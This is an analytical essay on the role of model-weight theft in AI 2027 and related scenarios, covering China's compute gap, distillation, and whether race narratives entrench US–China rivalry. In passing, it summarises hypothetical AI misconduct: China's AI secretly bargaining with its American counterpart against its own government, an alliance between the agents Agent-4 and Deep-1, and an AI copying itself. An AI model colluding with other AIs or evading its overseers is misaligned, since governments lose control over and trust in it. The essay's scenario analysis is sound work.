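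Distillation is probably the best substitute for theft, as long as American companies sell access to their best models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures that differ mainly in whether Washington acts on chips and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if it does, and only a few months ahead if it doesn't. The close race doesn't require anyone to steal weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells the models that Chinese companies copy.

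Published weights also help followers. In the story, an open-weight model matches OpenBrain's Agent-0 by early 2026. Chinese developers often publish their models, so an advance at one company can spread to the others, although Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best models private. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

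It is harder to say how much Chinese progress is independent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking for coding agents, and Bloomberg Intelligence took Moonshot's Kimi as a sign that GLM-5.2's success was not isolated. But American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 partly on data from Claude.

American companies would race each other even if China dropped out. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, competitors one month behind OpenBrain give it a stronger reason to hurry than DeepCent does.

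### What limits a stolen model

A successful theft can also change little, most obviously because the thief has too few chips. China's chip shortage is worse than in the story, where DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site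 will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

China is unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

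The story's figures show that a thief needs enough computing power to make full use of a stolen model. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for their experiments. A rival with half the computing power could run as many copies on 12% of its chips and have plenty left for experiments. A rival with one-fourteenth would need 84% of its chips for the copies and could run less than a twentieth of OpenBrain's experiments, so the copies could test few of their ideas. The AI Futures Project's argument about Chinese talent applies just as well to a stolen model.

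The one-fourteenth figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese companies have other chips. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. But an intelligence service would probably hesitate to put stolen weights in a rented data centre abroad, where the owner or a foreign government might find them.

A chip shortage affects training less than one might expect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's share of total computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, and noted that even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. China can therefore build models that come close to America's. It has more trouble using them widely and trying many research ideas at once, which is what a thief would want a stolen research model for.

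Fast progress also makes a theft less valuable. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, a month after China steals Agent-2, and DeepCent needs about a month to get the stolen model running well. At OpenBrain's pace that spring, each further month of delay would have set China back four or five months of ordinary progress, and by June each month would have set it back almost a year.

Sabotage is a weaker limit. Dean estimates that American attacks slow DeepCent by 10% in August 2027 and 40% in December. (One of his footnotes describes the August figure as China slowing OpenBrain, but the main text and the table's labels support the first reading.) Without sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier in August would have been about 11 instead of 10, so the attacks undo very little of the theft's effect by then.

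The theft protects China from sabotage by narrowing the gap in hacking ability. In August OpenBrain's AI can handle 400-hour hacking jobs and DeepCent's can handle 100-hour ones, a fourfold advantage that is well short of the 10 to 50 times Dean thought necessary. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its AI would have managed jobs of about 11 hours, and the American advantage would have been about 36 times. The United States could then have done serious damage in August rather than December. China's sealed data centres would still have been hard to reach, but its own AI would have been much less help in defending them.

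### A chain of particular events

Other critics think the story depends too much on events that might easily not happen. One reader doubted that China would stop at one or two thefts. Another, commenting on *Why America Wins*, was surprised that the scenario left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off".

The authors partly agree. They write in *AI 2027* that they explored many other branches and are "not particularly attached" to the one they published. *Why America Wins* goes further, claiming that small differences in how well America enforces its chip controls could decide which country dominates the future. They also expect China to be in a strong position if AI begins to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s, since China may be making its own advanced chips by then. One of them told a reader that China had a very serious chance of overtaking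 the United States after 2030.

America's advantage in computing power may be larger than *Why America Wins* assumed, at least for now. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander put it at ten times and growing, twice the earlier figure.

Both kinds of critic can be right, because they are talking about different claims. America and China could still be expected to compete over AI if almost any single event were removed from the scenario. But the prediction that China will be two months behind in the autumn of 2027, just when a safety team asks for a pause, depends on the theft happening when it does, China quickly putting the stolen model to use, and no second theft taking place.

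How much the theft adds to the chance of a close race therefore depends on China's other ways of keeping up. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that China stays within a few months of the lead without a theft, and a 30% chance that a theft brings it that close if it otherwise wouldn't be. The chance of a close race is then 65%, and the theft contributes 15 points of it. If the first chance is only 10%, the total falls to 37%, and the theft contributes 27 points, almost three-quarters. If the November restrictions work, China will have fewer other ways to keep up, and a theft would be worth more to it.

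### Three roles for a theft

A theft can be a necessary cause of a race, meaning the race would not be close without it. It can be an accelerant, making an existing race faster, closer or more hostile. Or it can be mainly a dramatic device, making an existing rivalry vivid even though the story would end much the same way without it.

| Case | Role of the theft | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
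| *AI 2027* | Accelerant | A race with China six or seven months behind |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-2 | Accelerant | Three American companies a month apart |
| The same scenario, Agent-4 | Necessary cause | No Chinese lead in November and no alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-1 |
| "Arms Race" | Mostly a dramatic device | Two national projects, China behind, a crisis over Taiwan |
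| "Diplomacy" | None: the AI copies itself and the governments cooperate | – |
| "Take-off", Two Moonshots, Anthropic's *2028* | None | The whole race |
| *Situational Awareness* | Necessary cause, with secrets mattering before weights | America years ahead |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None of the three: theft may relieve the pressure | Rivals who fear American dominance |
| Intelligence Rising | Accelerant, often on the last turn | Two blocs racing to deploy |
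| AI Futures Project's exercise | Depends on the starting point and on who plays China | Whatever the players choose |
| Red Kraken | None: China's advanced AI is a premise | The whole conflict |

"Arms Race" is the most debatable entry, because the theft does alarm China's leaders and lead to sanctions. But China moves on Taiwan because it is behind, and it would have been behind even if it had stolen nothing.

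*Situational Awareness* depends most on theft. Aschenbrenner expects a comfortable American lead if the companies can keep their secrets and weights, so for him nearly all the danger of a close race comes from poor security. His case is weaker if distillation, rented chips and its own research can keep China within a year of the lead. He also thought China might make the race close by building giant data centres faster than America could, though the evidence from Inner Mongolia suggests this is some way off.

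## Do theft stories entrench the picture of a US–China race?

A story about a theft may also affect the real competition by influencing its readers. *AI 2027* portrays China as a country that steals from a more advanced America. Critics argue that such stories help bring about a race by making it look inevitable and making an agreement look naive.

### The case against race stories

The feared effect depends on both governments reacting to each other. American officials who believe that China is racing will put winning first, resist rules that slow American companies and see little point in negotiating. Chinese officials then see a rival trying to dominate them, which gives them a reason to start the race that the Americans thought was already under way. This can happen without anyone lying, and by the end both governments' fears are justified. A theft could strengthen the effect, because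 it gives Americans a grievance and suggests that China would cheat on any deal.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early version of the argument, treating talk of a race as a risk in itself, alongside the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, went further. It concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

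In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts as plausible the theory behind the race, that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to the claim that China is already competing for such a lasting lead.

Much of the evidence concerns who tells the story and what they gain from it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, goes back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz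 warned that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Politicians of both parties have also described AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and senators from each party who, at a hearing in May 2025, spoke of beating China. It mainly argues that this framing has led America to sacrifice regulation at home.

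A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and such a motive is more plausible for some theft stories than for others. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants AI development to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a race is under way. But they distinguish *AI 2027* from the companies and officials who call for a race, because it predicts one without endorsing it.

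Theft also fits poorly with the idea that somebody wins the race. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that AI competition has no finish line, and a lead is worth less if rivals can copy it. A reader could therefore take a theft story as a reason not to race. The officials in *AI 2027* draw the opposite lesson, and tighten security around the next model while OpenBrain speeds up.

Some of the criticism comes from China. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (Ding, 2025) presents the supposed AI threat from China as the latest form of an American anxiety that dates from the Cold War. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

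The most direct evidence of harm is an anecdote from Shanghai. In July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference began there, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Critics would predict this effect, but the remark is one person's view of a government plan, and a published scenario has much less influence in Beijing than official American policy.

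### Is China racing towards AGI?

The criticism that theft stories entrench the picture of a US–China race is strongest if China is not already racing. If it is, the stories are closer to a warning about the race than a cause of it.

Several signs from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Beijing has other priorities. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and no country won a race for either. The government also hasn't visibly pooled the country's computing power.

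Spending also suggests that China is not racing the United States. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Ng attributes China's emphasis on applications partly to its shortage of chips and capital, which makes it unwise to bet everything on scale. China might act differently if it had more of both, so its low spending is weaker evidence of what its leaders want than their own plans are.

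Other specialists take Chinese ambitions for AGI more seriously. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, lists first a myth about the Chinese term for AGI. Transformer's article treats that term as a sign of modest aims, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the large companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

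China's leaders have become more visible on AI. Wong (2025) notes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* that Xi Jinping called on the country in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI", without naming the United States. In 2026 Xi appeared in person at the World AI Conference for the first time and gave a rare speech on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* discussed the speech alongside the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which seemed timed to coincide with it. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

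Some of the disagreement is about what people mean by "AGI" and "China." Asia Society found that Chinese developers use AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at Oxford, advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The second question matters because a company founder can be racing to build AGI when the planning ministry is not.

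In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. I think the public record since then also favors the Skeptic. It is more consistent with a country that wants to lead in AI and use it widely than with one organized around reaching superintelligence first, though it can't rule out that China's leaders have privately changed their minds.

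This conclusion casts more doubt on the "China Wakes Up" chapter of *AI 2027* than on the theft. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity still has reason to steal a good model, just as governments steal other industrial technology. But it would have less reason to wait for a model that can do AI research, and might take whichever model was easiest to get. The distillation that American companies complain about looks more like this than like the February theft from OpenBrain.

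### How AI 2027 reached Chinese readers

Chinese articles about *AI 2027* appeared within a day of its publication in April 2025. Readers in mainland China could still open the scenario's website without a VPN. This is surprising, since the plot includes Chinese spies, a Chinese AI that betrays the Communist Party and, in one ending, the Party's fall.

Most of the early coverage left those parts out. A long article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, cut everything about China from its timeline, which went from job losses in late 2026 to "Agent-2 is born" in March 2027, skipping the month of the theft. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopping before the section on the race with China. A writer for Tencent News did keep the mid-2026 heading about China waking up, and joked that it had already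 woken ahead of schedule.

Writers on smaller sites were freer. The blogger Liu Wei described the theft of the weights but thinly disguised China as "East Big". Another writer covered the theft and Taiwan in "A Science Fiction Article", which had 24 views two weeks later.

The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. Some called the scenario "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy, while at least one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. A few responded by urging Beijing to take Taiwan. Those comments are a small example of the reaction that critics of race stories fear, though they came from anonymous users rather than policymakers.

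Outsiders can't tell whether the writers censored themselves, their editors cut the passages, or an official told them to leave the passages out. The website might have been open because Beijing did not yet regard AGI as a sensitive security matter, or because too few people were reading for a censor to care. Most of the posts attracted little attention. Many Chinese readers in those first days read a story about dangerous AI that left out both the theft and the race.

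### What the authors reply

*AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but don't endorse everything that happens in either ending. Shortly before the committee votes in the scenario, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that "there's an arms race on" and that America has to be first. In the race ending, people who accept that argument help to get nearly everyone killed. Meanwhile, China joins European leaders at summits that demand a pause.

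This is a good defence against the charge of promoting a race, but a weaker one against the charge of entrenching the idea. A reader can reject the characters' decision and still come away believing that China will pool its companies, steal the weights and end up two months behind. AI 2027 also aims to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", so it is fair to ask which course it might lead readers to favour.

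The slowdown ending includes a deal between the two countries in 2028, but China's AI secretly bargains with its American counterpart at its own government's expense, and by about 2030 an AI-assisted uprising has removed the Party from power. A Chinese official could read even this deal as an American victory.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, answers the criticism better. Published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction", it describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues, who want to avert a race, cite *AI 2040* among the proposals for international limits on AI. The group puts the chance that anything like it happens at only 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours Podcast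 interview with Kokotajlo.

The plan would also remove one motive for theft, because companies would publish how they train their models, leaving few algorithmic secrets to steal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because he expects that slowing American AI development would also slow China's.

In the same interview Kokotajlo pointed out that spying need not prevent cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the Second World War, while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project and Americans tried to stop them. The precedent is useful, but the two countries had a common enemy. Investigators also didn't identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs until 1949, so the discovery of how much he had given away never tested the wartime alliance.

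One reader of *AI 2040* raised a problem for the critics too, which is that a politician who sees AI and China as separate issues has no reason to negotiate with Beijing about AI. Governments may need to believe they are in a dangerous competition before they will sign a treaty to limit it, as happened with nuclear weapons.

The remaining reply is that theft stories reflect real Chinese espionage. Chinese state hackers have stolen American government records and broken into telephone companies, so a story about the world's most valuable file would miss something important if it ignored China's intelligence services. That is a reason to include Chinese espionage, but not to treat it as the only espionage that matters. American agencies steal secrets too, and a scenario in which they never try to copy a Chinese model is accurate only while China has no model they want.

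### Who plays the thief in the exercises

Wargame players don't always depict the two countries as written stories do. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players of Intelligence Rising tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Thefts were common in the same games, so players could imagine China stealing research without imagining it as reckless. Most players were European or American, which makes this evidence about Western assumptions, not Chinese policy. Still, it counts against the idea that thinking about theft must lead people to caricature China.

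In RAND's *Cyber Surprise*, where China was ahead, the American players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting China's AI. A written scenario would be more realistic if it included a similar American attempt on DeepCent's models.

### Do scenarios change policy or opinion?

There seems to be no published study of whether reading *AI 2027*, or any similar scenario, changes what people think about China or what governments do. Critics' claims that such stories are self-fulfilling rest on plausible reasoning and on examples of officials and lobbyists using race language. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. This causal claim could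 be tested. *Analysing the US-China AI Cold War Narrative*, by He and Heeks, ends its review of the debate by inviting other scholars to re-examine the emotional power of such narratives.

*AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Reaching a reader that senior gave the scenario a chance to have influence, but doesn't show that it had any.

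The picture of a US–China AI race predates *AI 2027*, which can at most have reinforced it. American fears of losing such a race took hold in 2017, after China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022, and in late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Situational Awareness* appeared a few months before the commission's report, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the recommendation.

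Policy since then has also differed from *AI 2027*, in which the White House responds to Chinese progress by tightening chip controls. The real administration has loosened them several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Its members still talk about a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Transformer noted a report in May 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, so race language had not ruled out diplomacy.

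Many readers may not believe the story. In Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an American critic dismissed *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction", much as some commenters on Zhihu had.

Researchers could separate the effect of the theft from the effect of the frightening AI in the same story by giving people versions of one scenario with different culprits, such as China, a criminal gang or the model itself, and then asking whether they would support a pause or a treaty. If support was lower only among those who read about a Chinese theft, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.
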